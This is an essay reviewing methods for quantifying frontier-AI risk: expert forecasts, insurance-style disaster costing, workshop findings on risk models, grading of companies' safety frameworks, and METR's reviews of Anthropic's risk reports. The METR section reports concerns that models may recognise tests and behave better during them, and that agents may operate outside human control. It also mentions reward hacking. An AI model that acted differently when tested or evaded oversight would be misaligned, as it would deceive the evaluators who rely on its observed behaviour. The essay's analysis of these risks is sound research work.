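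*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a more basic problem than poor calibration. Nobody can list the events that frontier AI might cause, and a probability means little if the event is unspecified. A regulator assessing a new drug, by contrast, knows what liver damage is and needs to find out how often the drug causes it. The paper adds that people tend to judge future dangers by the worst they have already seen. On this view, the experts in the MIT study were dividing points among outcomes they could only partly imagine.

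One reply is that forecasters can use a broader class of events. *Forecasting AI Overview* introduces a series of essays that takes past catastrophes and extinctions as the base rate for an AI catastrophe, then adjusts for what is special about AI. This gives forecasters a defensible starting point, but the final estimate depends mostly on the adjustment, and the two sides in the adversarial collaboration would adjust in opposite directions.

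The lack of feedback is as serious a problem. A forecast for 2050 resolves only once, long after the decisions it was meant to inform. The Institute partly addresses this by also asking about nearer events. Its experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and they forecast FBI-reported cybercrime losses for 2026. Forecasters who do badly on these questions lose some credibility on the longer-term ones, though someone could predict cybercrime losses very well and still know little about the risk of extinction.

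Defenders of probabilities answer that officials rely on estimates even when they don't state them. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. It is worth the money if the annual chance of the disaster without it is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive has in effect judged the chance to be lower, and nobody can challenge that judgement without a stated figure. This argument seems right, but it supports a much more modest use of the estimates than headlines about them suggest. If all credible estimates are on one side of 0.2 per cent, the decision is clear even though the estimates differ. If they range from 0.02 to 2 per cent, the evidence doesn't settle the choice, and publishing the average would wrongly suggest that it does.

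A risk can also be large when its probability is low. The Institute's 0.3 per cent chance of more than 800 million deaths means at least 2.4 million expected deaths by 2030. The MIT panel's 21.5 per cent chance of passing a threshold of one million deaths would mean at least 215,000, even assuming that every catastrophe it had in mind was deadly. The Institute's forecast may therefore imply the greater expected loss, despite its lower probability. Critics can fairly reply that this arithmetic allows an unverifiable probability, multiplied by an enormous death toll, to outweigh every other consideration.

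Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and that 10 per cent is only a reference level for comparing domains. Yet they also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* repeats this as a case for substantial mitigation. That case may well be sound, but those frameworks assume that a probability means the same thing for every hazard. The rankings are probably more dependable than the absolute estimates, but even the rankings are close, since the top three domains have the same mean severity to two decimal places.

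### Costing a disaster without a probability

American terrorism insurance suggests a way to plan for unprecedented events without first agreeing how likely they are. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose copying this approach for AI. Under a programme that Congress created after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury shares extreme terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what the attack would cost them.

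The 2026 scenario has terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the coordinates, the types of building affected and an assumption about how quickly the cloud service recovers. Insurers check their own policies for property damage, lost business and disability claims, then work out how the loss would divide between themselves, other insurers and the government. Only the smallest insurers are exempt, and at least 90 per cent of those required to respond do so. In one scenario, where attacks on nuclear power plants released radioactive material, losses came to more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

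The exercise doesn't require an estimate of how likely the attack is. In the simple insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues set out, total losses depend on how often events happen and how much each one costs. The exercise estimates only the cost per event, which is the part insurers know most about. A collapsed cloud service costs a hospital much the same whether or not the attacker used AI. The exercise can show which firms would fail, how much the government would have to pay and which precautions would reduce the cost.

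Comparing the cost of a disaster with the price of a precaution also makes the probability question easier. If a disaster would cost $240 billion and a measure that reliably prevents it costs $240 million a year, the measure pays for itself when the annual chance of the disaster exceeds one in a thousand. Officials then need only judge whether the chance is above or below that figure.

Carpenter and colleagues also claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. The terrorism exercise doesn't do this, because an insurer prices the scenario it receives, however far-fetched. The 2025 proposal could, since one team would write scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their likelihood as well as their cost. But that would bring back the disputed probabilities, and the underwriters would have little data on which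 to base their estimates. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and recommends a federal incident database to supply it.

AI disasters might also spread further than a terrorist attack, with one failure setting off others across many countries, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the exercise would have to be expanded to cover them. It would still miss some harms, because insurers can price a ruined data centre but nobody holds a policy against the collapse of democracy or the gradual loss of human control. With only one scenario a year, officials also have to choose which disaster to cost, and they can hardly do that without some view of which ones are likely.

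## What expert workshops have contributed

At workshops, experts mostly argue about how to produce risk estimates, whereas surveys collect the estimates themselves. The workshop closest to this subject, reported by Jackson and colleagues in September 2026, brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance.

Jackson and colleagues set out to list the questions that researchers need to answer before governments can rely on risk models, and to separate those that need more data from those that need clearer concepts or new institutions. They do not try to answer these questions, and their paper contains no risk estimates.

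### Two proposals and five groups of questions

Jackson and colleagues compare the Bayesian network they proposed in January for setting thresholds with the scenario-based method of Murray and colleagues.

| | Scenario-based method | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One attacker, target and type of attack | A threshold that matters to a government |
| What the analyst models | The steps of the attack and AI's effect on each | The factors, including defences, that decide whether a threat crosses the threshold |
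| Result | A range for yearly damage | A probability of crossing the threshold |
| Main use | Finding weak steps and ranking defences | Triggering an audit or a pause |
| Progress so far | Nine cyber models with estimates | An illustrative diagram |

The methods overlap more than they appear to in the table, since Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates in a Bayesian network. Scenario models could also supply some of the probabilities for the threshold network.

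Nobody has yet run the two methods on the same problem, so this comparison covers only their designs. A direct test is possible because both groups have worked on phishing. Analysts could fill in the phishing network using the same evidence as the phishing model, extend the network from opened emails to financial losses, and compare the two estimates of how much damage AI adds. If the estimates differed, the analysts could look for the assumption responsible.

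The open questions fall into five groups: the structure of a risk model, its scope and level of detail, the evidence that goes into it, how to validate and update it, and which institutions should build and check it. One question about structure is whether different teams could share components, such as a standard list of the steps in an attack. Cyber modellers have such a list in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Two teams modelling loss of control would each have to invent their own steps, which would make their results hard to compare.

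### Where the participants agreed

Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need several risk models, that evaluators should build tests for specific scenarios, and that new evidence should prompt updates.

The call for tailored tests arose because evaluators simplify tasks so they can repeat tests and compare AI systems fairly, while modellers need to know what happens when victims differ and defenders fight back. SaferAI's team, for example, had to use hacking puzzles as a stand-in for tests of deception. A tailored test might have an AI system telephone a hospital's help desk, pose as a doctor and ask for a new password.

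Jackson and colleagues think much of the field's reliance on expert judgement makes up for the lack of such tests. Better tests would leave experts with less to guess, so the participants welcomed more open-ended evaluations, such as the simulated company networks of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Where they differed

Participants disagreed most about how detailed a model should be. Most accepted that a model should break a harm into some sequence of steps, but many doubted that finely divided models are worth the effort while data are so poor. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter goes further and argues that asking security experts to estimate the yearly damage directly would give a better estimate than any detailed model. The commenter thinks this is clearest when the experts know more about an AI system than just its test scores. A direct estimate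 could serve as one of several models, and a large gap between it and a detailed model's estimate would be a reason to check the detailed model for missing steps.

Participants also disagreed about whom to ask for estimates. They thought that useful estimates require people who know both a specialist field and AI, and such people are rare. Some suggested using generalist forecasters with good records, who can match specialists on certain tasks. Others doubted that this would work for questions as technical as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. The laboratory trial with novices offers little support for either side, since specialists and skilled forecasters both greatly overestimated how many people would finish the core tasks. The simplest way to settle this would be to have both groups forecast the results of many such trials and compare their scores.

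Participants also disagreed about simulated experts. Some worried that the method was new and lacked validation, but there was also a strong wish to test it because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues point to AutoElicit, a system by Capstick and colleagues in which a language model drafts the starting probabilities for a statistical model and experts correct them in ordinary language. Its designers validated it on structured tasks such as classifying patients, where predictions can be compared with real outcomes. No such outcomes are available for a question about how many criminals will take up AI. For future research, Jackson and colleagues prioritise comparing language models over comparing ways of prompting them.

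The participants did not agree on what standard of validation a model of an unprecedented catastrophe should meet, how often to update such a model, or which kind of diagram suits which risk.

### Why use several models

Jackson and colleagues call the preference for several models a point of "emerging consensus", both because different questions need different models and because nobody knows which model structure is right. An analysis that uses a single model depends entirely on that model's assumptions.

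Weather forecasters have a similar problem. They run several models that represent the atmosphere in slightly different ways, and can combine the forecasts by a method called Bayesian model averaging, which researchers also use in climate science and the study of epidemics:

**Combined forecast = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + wₙ × fₙ**

Each f is one model's forecast and each w is that model's weight. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well each model has predicted past outcomes:

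**New weight = (old weight × probability the model gave to what happened) / (sum of the same product over all models)**

Suppose two models start with equal weights. One gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on every day of a month, and the other gives 60 per cent. It then rains on 10 of the 30 days. That record is about 70 times as probable under the first model as under the second, so a single month of data raises the first model's weight from 50 to almost 99 per cent.

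Catastrophes provide almost no such evidence. The two models from the discussion of validation put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 and 1 per cent. If the models start with equal weights, ten years without a catastrophe shift the weights only to about 52–48 and lower the combined forecast from 0.55 to 0.53 per cent.

Analysts could weight the models by how well they predict ransomware, but predicting ransomware well is only weak evidence that a model can predict rarer attacks. With equal weights, the result depends on who submits models. If one team submits three versions of a model and a rival submits one model, the first team gets three-quarters of the total weight. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models but leave open how to combine them and how to explain the result to policymakers when the models disagree.

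### When models disagree on damage but agree on what to do

Jackson and colleagues argue that, for many decisions, whether models agree on the best measures may matter more than whether any of them predicts the damage accurately. In this invented example, two models assess the same three defences against ransomware.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $900 million |
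| Damage prevented by better backups | $40 million | $270 million |
| Damage prevented by tighter access to AI | $25 million | $180 million |
| Damage prevented by staff training | $10 million | $45 million |

The totals differ ninefold, but both models rank backups first, access second and training third. If the three measures cost the same, a government that could afford only one could choose backups without knowing which total was right.

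Once costs are included, the two models can rank the measures differently. Suppose better backups cost $30 million a year and tighter access costs $10 million. Under model A, tighter access is the better choice, with a net benefit of $15 million against $10 million for backups. Under model B, backups are better, with a net benefit of $240 million against $170 million for tighter access. To choose between them, the government would then need to know roughly how large the damage is.

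*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of the field by Ziosi and colleagues at Oxford, describes a technique for such cases called robust decision making. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well across them, rather than averaging them into a single forecast. In the example, tighter access is worth its cost under both models and is never far from the best choice in model A, but it gives up $70 million under model B. The government still has to decide how much that possible loss matters. Ziosi and colleagues say that such techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

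Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share experts or data, because they may share the same mistakes. If n models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then averaging the models reduces error only as much as this number of independent models would:

**Effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Ten models with a correlation of 0.8 between them provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk models, but they clearly share some sources. For instance, Fred Heiding led the phishing experiment that provides the best evidence for the threshold network and co-wrote the study containing the nine cyber models. If that experiment overstated how well AI-written messages work, both phishing models' estimates could be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Agreement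 would be much more convincing if the teams had recruited different experts and used different data.

Jackson and colleagues add that disagreement can be useful because it shows which assumptions affect the result most. This works best when the models differ in only a few known ways. If two teams choose different scenarios, experts and diagrams, nobody can tell which choice caused their results to differ. The teams would learn more if they also swapped one component at a time, such as the estimated number of attackers, and recalculated.

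### Keeping a register of assumptions

Validating a whole model may be impossible, but its authors can at least keep track of what it assumes. The workshop paper proposes a record of the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are. When something changes, they can look up which parts of the model it affects. A register for the nine cyber models of December 2025 might have included these entries:

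| Assumption | Basis in 2025 | Event that should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench scores distinguish the most capable AI systems | No system could solve all the puzzles | A system reaches the maximum score |
| Every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI system | Determined attackers could usually get around safeguards | A developer withholds its best system from the public |
| Attackers adopt AI faster than defenders | The team's judgement | Many firms use AI to find and fix their own flaws |
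| No attack succeeds by a route outside the model | Simplification | Investigators report an attack that fits none of the modelled routes |

Claude Mythos Preview would have been a reason to reopen the first two entries in April 2026, only four months after SaferAI published its risk models. The system saturated Cybench, which suggests more risk than that test could register. But it went only to vetted partners, which suggests that fewer criminals could use it, and a modeller who followed only the test scores would have missed that restriction.

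The participants named several sources to watch, including threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how people use AI systems through developers' APIs. The logs may be the most informative, but they belong to the developers, so an outside team that keeps a register might not know when its entries are no longer true.

### When to update

The participants generally agreed that risk models should be updated when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Jackson and colleagues suggest four plausible triggers: the release of a much more capable AI system, the discovery of a new kind of attack campaign, the results of a new capability test, and the failure of a core assumption. A yearly review could leave a risk model out of date for eleven months after a major release, or waste experts' time in a year when little had changed.

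Established standards change much more slowly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO, the international standards body, reviews its standards every five years. It also describes a rule that medical device manufacturers may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically checking how the differences could affect the hazards. AI modellers could adopt the same rule, applying an old risk model to a new system only after checking whether any difference, such as an ability to work unsupervised for days, invalidates an entry in the register.

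It is hard to decide which events are large enough to trigger a new expert panel. If four major AI releases a year each required a new human panel for all nine cyber models, SaferAI would have to run 36 panels a year, each taking up to a month of part-time work. A graded response would be more practical. When a new system scores higher on a test that still works, analysts can estimate the new risk from the experts' existing answers. They would need a new panel only when scores reach the test's ceiling or a core assumption fails.

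Some changes will not trigger a review. A criminal group can adapt an AI system on its own computers without producing any announcement, test result or usage log. Keeping a fixed review date as a backstop therefore seems sensible, and is consistent with what the participants said.

### Matching a model to its use

Jackson and colleagues also argue that whether a model is good enough depends on its purpose. A partial model may rank mitigations correctly if it represents the routes to harm well enough to show where each mitigation acts. However, a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound on the risk.

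Conversely, a model cautious enough to enforce a limit may rank mitigations badly. Suppose the chance that some employee falls for a deceptive email is about 30 per cent, and training would cut it to 20 per cent. An analyst who wants a safe upper estimate might assume that somebody always falls for it. The estimate is then 100 per cent with or without training, so training appears worthless. Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of distortion when people use one model to answer different questions.

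How simple a model needs to be also depends on its use. If a regulator announces a limit in advance, different teams must be able to run the model and get nearly the same result, which favours a simple model that requires few judgements. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar threat can accept a more elaborate model that only the people who built it know how to run.

However, a developer with two models of the same threat may be tempted to use the partial one to argue that its system is within the limit, and the cautious one to argue that an expensive safeguard would achieve nothing. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to state, before they see the results, which model they will use for each question.

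### How much weight the workshop can bear

Jackson and colleagues do not say when the workshop took place, what its agenda was, how they chose the participants or how many supported each view. "Some participants" could mean two people or fifteen. Even exact counts would be weak evidence of what experts in the wider field think. If 15 of 22 randomly chosen experts supported a proposal, support among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 84 per cent, and nothing suggests that these 22 were chosen at random.

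The paper also mixes the workshop discussion with later analysis. Jackson and colleagues say that participants preferred using several models and had doubts about detail. They do not say who made the case for weighted averaging or argued that different uses need different strengths of evidence, so these may be their own views.

Six of the eleven authors had helped to write one of the two proposals or the cyber study that applies the scenario method. Because they included people who had worked on each method, the paper is unlikely to favour one unfairly. But both groups have an interest in more quantitative modelling, and the conclusion that the field needs several models rejects neither proposal. The arguments for using several models are good regardless of who makes them. Still, a panel of outsiders might have been more willing to recommend dropping one of the methods.

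The paper is most persuasive where it reports doubts, because professional risk modellers have little to gain from saying that their estimates may be lower bounds, that they cannot agree on a validation standard, or that detailed models may give a false sense of accuracy. A workshop can show which questions specialists find hard and where they disagree, but agreement among 22 people who read the same research does not show that an answer is right, since they can easily share a mistake.

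An older meeting supports this distinction. On 20 October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the OECD gathered a small group of experts to discuss future risks from AI. They expected it to be an important milestone when AI systems began to act directly on the world, for example through the internet, and warned that programmers might lose work before low-wage workers did. They also discussed "reward hacking", in which an AI system exploits a badly specified goal. These were good questions to raise in 2022, but the experts admitted that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are".

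The OECD followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars attributing remarks to speakers, but still published a participant list with the names and employers of all 20 people. Readers can see that the outside experts came mainly from AI companies, universities and research groups concerned with long-term risk, and the OECD noted that it would need broader input. Organisers of future workshops on risk modelling could also publish such lists, take anonymous votes before and after each discussion, as in a Delphi process, and publish the counts. The votes would take almost no effort and would show whether an apparent consensus existed beforehand or formed around the most persuasive speaker.

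### Other meetings and the Oxford review

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop in Singapore on 3 December 2024. According to Concordia AI, more than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries discussed how to identify, measure, reduce and monitor AI risks. The published summary reflects "some common views", and the organisers say that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

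The summary suggests that formal testing standards "may be premature" and that evaluators should be free to try different approaches. It also calls for clear thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, but a threshold is hard to enforce if every developer tests for it differently. The standard reporting that the later workshop called for would partly solve this problem. Evaluators could still design their own tests, but would have to report details such as how many attempts they allowed and which tools the AI system had.

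It is less clear that *Safety Frameworks and Standards* resulted from a meeting. Its file name includes "post-convening memo", but the text doesn't record who met, when they met or what they discussed. Ziosi and colleagues compare the safety policies of five AI companies with international risk standards. Among other things, they ask companies to explain how they combine the results of different methods into one judgement of risk. The 22 experts faced the same problem with several models, and neither group offers a solution.

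*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is the broadest of these agendas. It came out of the second meeting, in May 2026, of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a series that Singapore began in April 2025. It updates an earlier list of research priorities to account for more capable AI agents and growing misuse. Because it covers AI safety research in general, only a small part of it concerns risk modelling.

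The Oxford review drew on published literature rather than a meeting. Ziosi and colleagues identified 39 open problems across the stages of risk management and named the people best placed to work on each. They classified nearly half as a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, about a third as a failure to carry out accepted practices, and about a fifth as a lack of scientific or technical consensus. If this classification is right, more research alone will not be enough, because many of the problems require developers and regulators to apply what they already know.

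However, the number of problems listed in an area is a poor measure of its importance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers have hardly studied it.

| Topic | Singapore workshop, 2024 | Workshop of 22 experts | Oxford review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | AI agents and biological design tools | How many scenarios are enough | Misuse, supply chains and events without precedent |
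| Measuring risk | Matching tests to types of risk | Several models, tailored tests, expert judgement | Combining different kinds of evidence |
| Accepting risk | Thresholds that trigger safeguards | Evidence strong enough to enforce a limit | Judging the total risk of a system |
| Reducing risk | Several layers of safeguards | Using models to rank measures | Whether safeguards last and how to measure their effect |
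| Following up | Incentives to report incidents | Assumption registers and update triggers | Linking usage and incident data to earlier analysis |

The Oxford review covers total risk in the most depth. Companies usually decide separately whether each risk is acceptable, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to combine those decisions. An established principle, "globally at least equivalent", allows one risk to increase if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere makes up for it. Applying this to AI would mean deciding how large a reduction in fraud could make up for a slightly greater chance of a biological attack. The risk models described so far could estimate both quantities, but not how much of one should offset the other. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

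All three agendas include linking thresholds more clearly to evidence and tests more closely to real harm. This agreement is some evidence that the questions matter, but the groups were not independent. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote both the Oxford review and the paper on the 22-expert workshop, and Concordia AI staff contributed to the review.

### Workshops that feed into regulation

The European Commission's AI Office is using workshops to build risk models for its work. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical support, in six lots covering CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation and other subjects, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). In the tender notice, *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission asks contractors to hold several risk modelling workshops with the AI Office. Each set of workshops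 is meant to produce a risk model, scenarios and matching thresholds to guide test design.

The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN contract. It will provide threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios and assessments of frontier systems, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), another member, lists SaferAI and GovAI among its partners. Their work will have more direct consequences than a list of open questions, because an error in the agreed scenarios could affect the thresholds and then the tests.

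The AI Office also holds workshops for people who test AI systems. The planned agenda of one covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, major accidents and loss of control, according to BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*. For a 2026 workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators, the European Commission published its criteria for choosing participants, which were experience of high-quality evaluations, a strong record of writing on the subject, or both. The criteria let readers judge what kind of expert took part, but they favour people already established in the field, who may be less likely to question its methods.

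Workshops could also help define the "state of the art" that the EU's Code of Practice requires but does not specify. *A call for better risk modelling* suggests that researchers use workshops or surveys to decide which risk models are best, after which the AI Office could require companies to use them. This would fill the gap, but it would give legal force to methods that nobody has validated, and the modellers choosing them would often be judging their own work.

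In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding process. Any researcher, company or civil society group could submit evidence for a method, and the AI Office would formally assess it with help from a scientific panel. A method would have to be technically feasible, proportionate to the burden it imposes, and open to independent checking. Three of the authors also co-wrote the paper on the 22-expert workshop, so their view is not wholly independent either, but the criteria are useful.

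Weighted averaging of several models is feasible, but today it would be hard to make affordable or to verify. Building several models is expensive, and outsiders could check the arithmetic but not whether the weights were right. A register of assumptions does much better on both counts, because it costs little and an outsider can compare each entry with the evidence.

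## Reviews of company practice, and who should build and check the models

Outsiders can check a developer's assumptions only if the developer reveals them and the evidence behind them. Twelve developers have published their safety policies, often called frameworks. Several have also begun to let outside reviewers see some of the evidence.

### Grading the safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its competitors on each criterion.

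| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Copying one another's practices could help companies most with governance and least with risk analysis, where the methods may still need work. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept.

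Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. They start from fixed categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A threat model written after the company has chosen its categories can add detail to a known danger but is unlikely to reveal a new one. For loss of control, companies mostly describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will use.

Many of the promises are also too vague to check. Companies say they "may consider" pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. This vagueness may help them legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and a promise to consider pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a particular test score.

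The grades measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The criteria also follow a framework that staff at SaferAI, the organisation behind the grading, had helped propose, so a low score partly reflects how far a policy departs from one group's ideal. Policies keep changing too, and the 34 per cent score is for a version of Anthropic's policy that predates the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

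Such gradings could still help regulators apply the tests that Eder and colleagues propose for the state of the art: feasibility, proportionality and independent checking. If one developer already follows a practice, that is good evidence that others could too, so the best existing practices make a reasonable minimum. Independent reviewers cannot check whether a developer has kept a promise to act "as appropriate". They could check compliance with a numerical limit on risk, but no developer has yet shown that it can work with one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* describes a separate effort to agree on common risk tiers, and acknowledges that a complete standard will take further work.

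### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, has reviewed one developer's arguments in much more detail. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models. One section covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

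The case on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims, which express likelihood in words. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and is unknown to the company. Another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 80 per cent would put the chance that the misalignment exists and the company's defences would fail at 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. A second reader who takes them to mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent would get 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent, which is ten times higher even though both readers accept the argument as written.

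Critics can see which claim in the written argument to dispute, and a precise figure would be no better supported than the words. But Anthropic could attach a range to each claim, like the likelihood bands of Wisakanto and colleagues. Readers could then see how much the risk had changed when the rating moved from "very low" to "low".

To give ranges, Anthropic would also have to state how far its arguments depend on one another. It gives four reasons for thinking that unknown misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If models recognise tests and behave better during them, more than one of these reasons could fail at once. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, and METR (2026) raised it in March in its review of an earlier report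 on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

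METR's reviews of the company's case on automated research followed a similar pattern. The concern is that AI could take over research and development, with catastrophic results.

| Review | Subject | What METR could see | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report did not establish this |
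| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Risk probably low, but the report could not rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold |

In its May review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests suggested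 that the model could not do the work, as did the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

A developer can therefore be right about the risk without having shown it. This matters more as AI improves. METR's agreement in October was also based mainly on limited capability, and that reason weakens with each more capable system. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already reached their ceiling, according to the commentary on the August report, so the company is losing its ability to show that its models' capabilities are limited.

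### Evidence the public cannot see

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August report but had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring of AI systems was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR then got much better access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most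 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competing developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and describe some of it. The public got a better-informed verdict than in October, but saw much less of the evidence behind it.

A company's public report can be vaguer than the private version. For example, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but most readers would probably not have guessed that the figure was so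 close to two. A rounded estimate with a range also seems unlikely to have helped a competitor much more than that sentence.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a system is this close to a limit, readers need to know how close it is, and a phrase such as "not yet" obscures that.

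Redaction does not always remove so much. In a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside those companies would start to operate outside human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since evidence about how fast a company's research is going is commercially valuable in itself, which gives the company more reason to hide it.

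Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public sees a summary while vetted reviewers and regulators see more. In medicine, governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu partly because of published claims that it kept people out of hospital. Researchers at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, spent years getting the full trial reports from the manufacturer, and in 2014 concluded that there was no good evidence for the claim. A tiered system for AI would need reviewers who can demand the full evidence without such delays. The public summary would need to include the risk estimate itself and say what is missing.

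### Who builds the models and who checks them

Jackson and colleagues propose that developers build a baseline risk model and outsiders challenge it. Developers are the obvious choice to build the first model because they hold the test results and usage logs. American nuclear regulation has a similar arrangement, in which plant operators prepare their own risk assessments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks them against its own models of the plants.

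The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when the outside check is weak. The US regulator let Boeing do much of the safety work on the aircraft. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in a new control system within four seconds. A congressional inquiry found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and that the company had not told the regulator. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. A reviewer who had read only Boeing's assessment would have had little reason to question the four-second assumption.

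METR's October review had the same weakness because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. In May METR could compare the company's argument with its own tests, which is a much stronger check. The EU's AI Office may eventually do this for several kinds of risk, using the models it has commissioned from contractors.

The workshop paper also proposes that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. The usual cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, though those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

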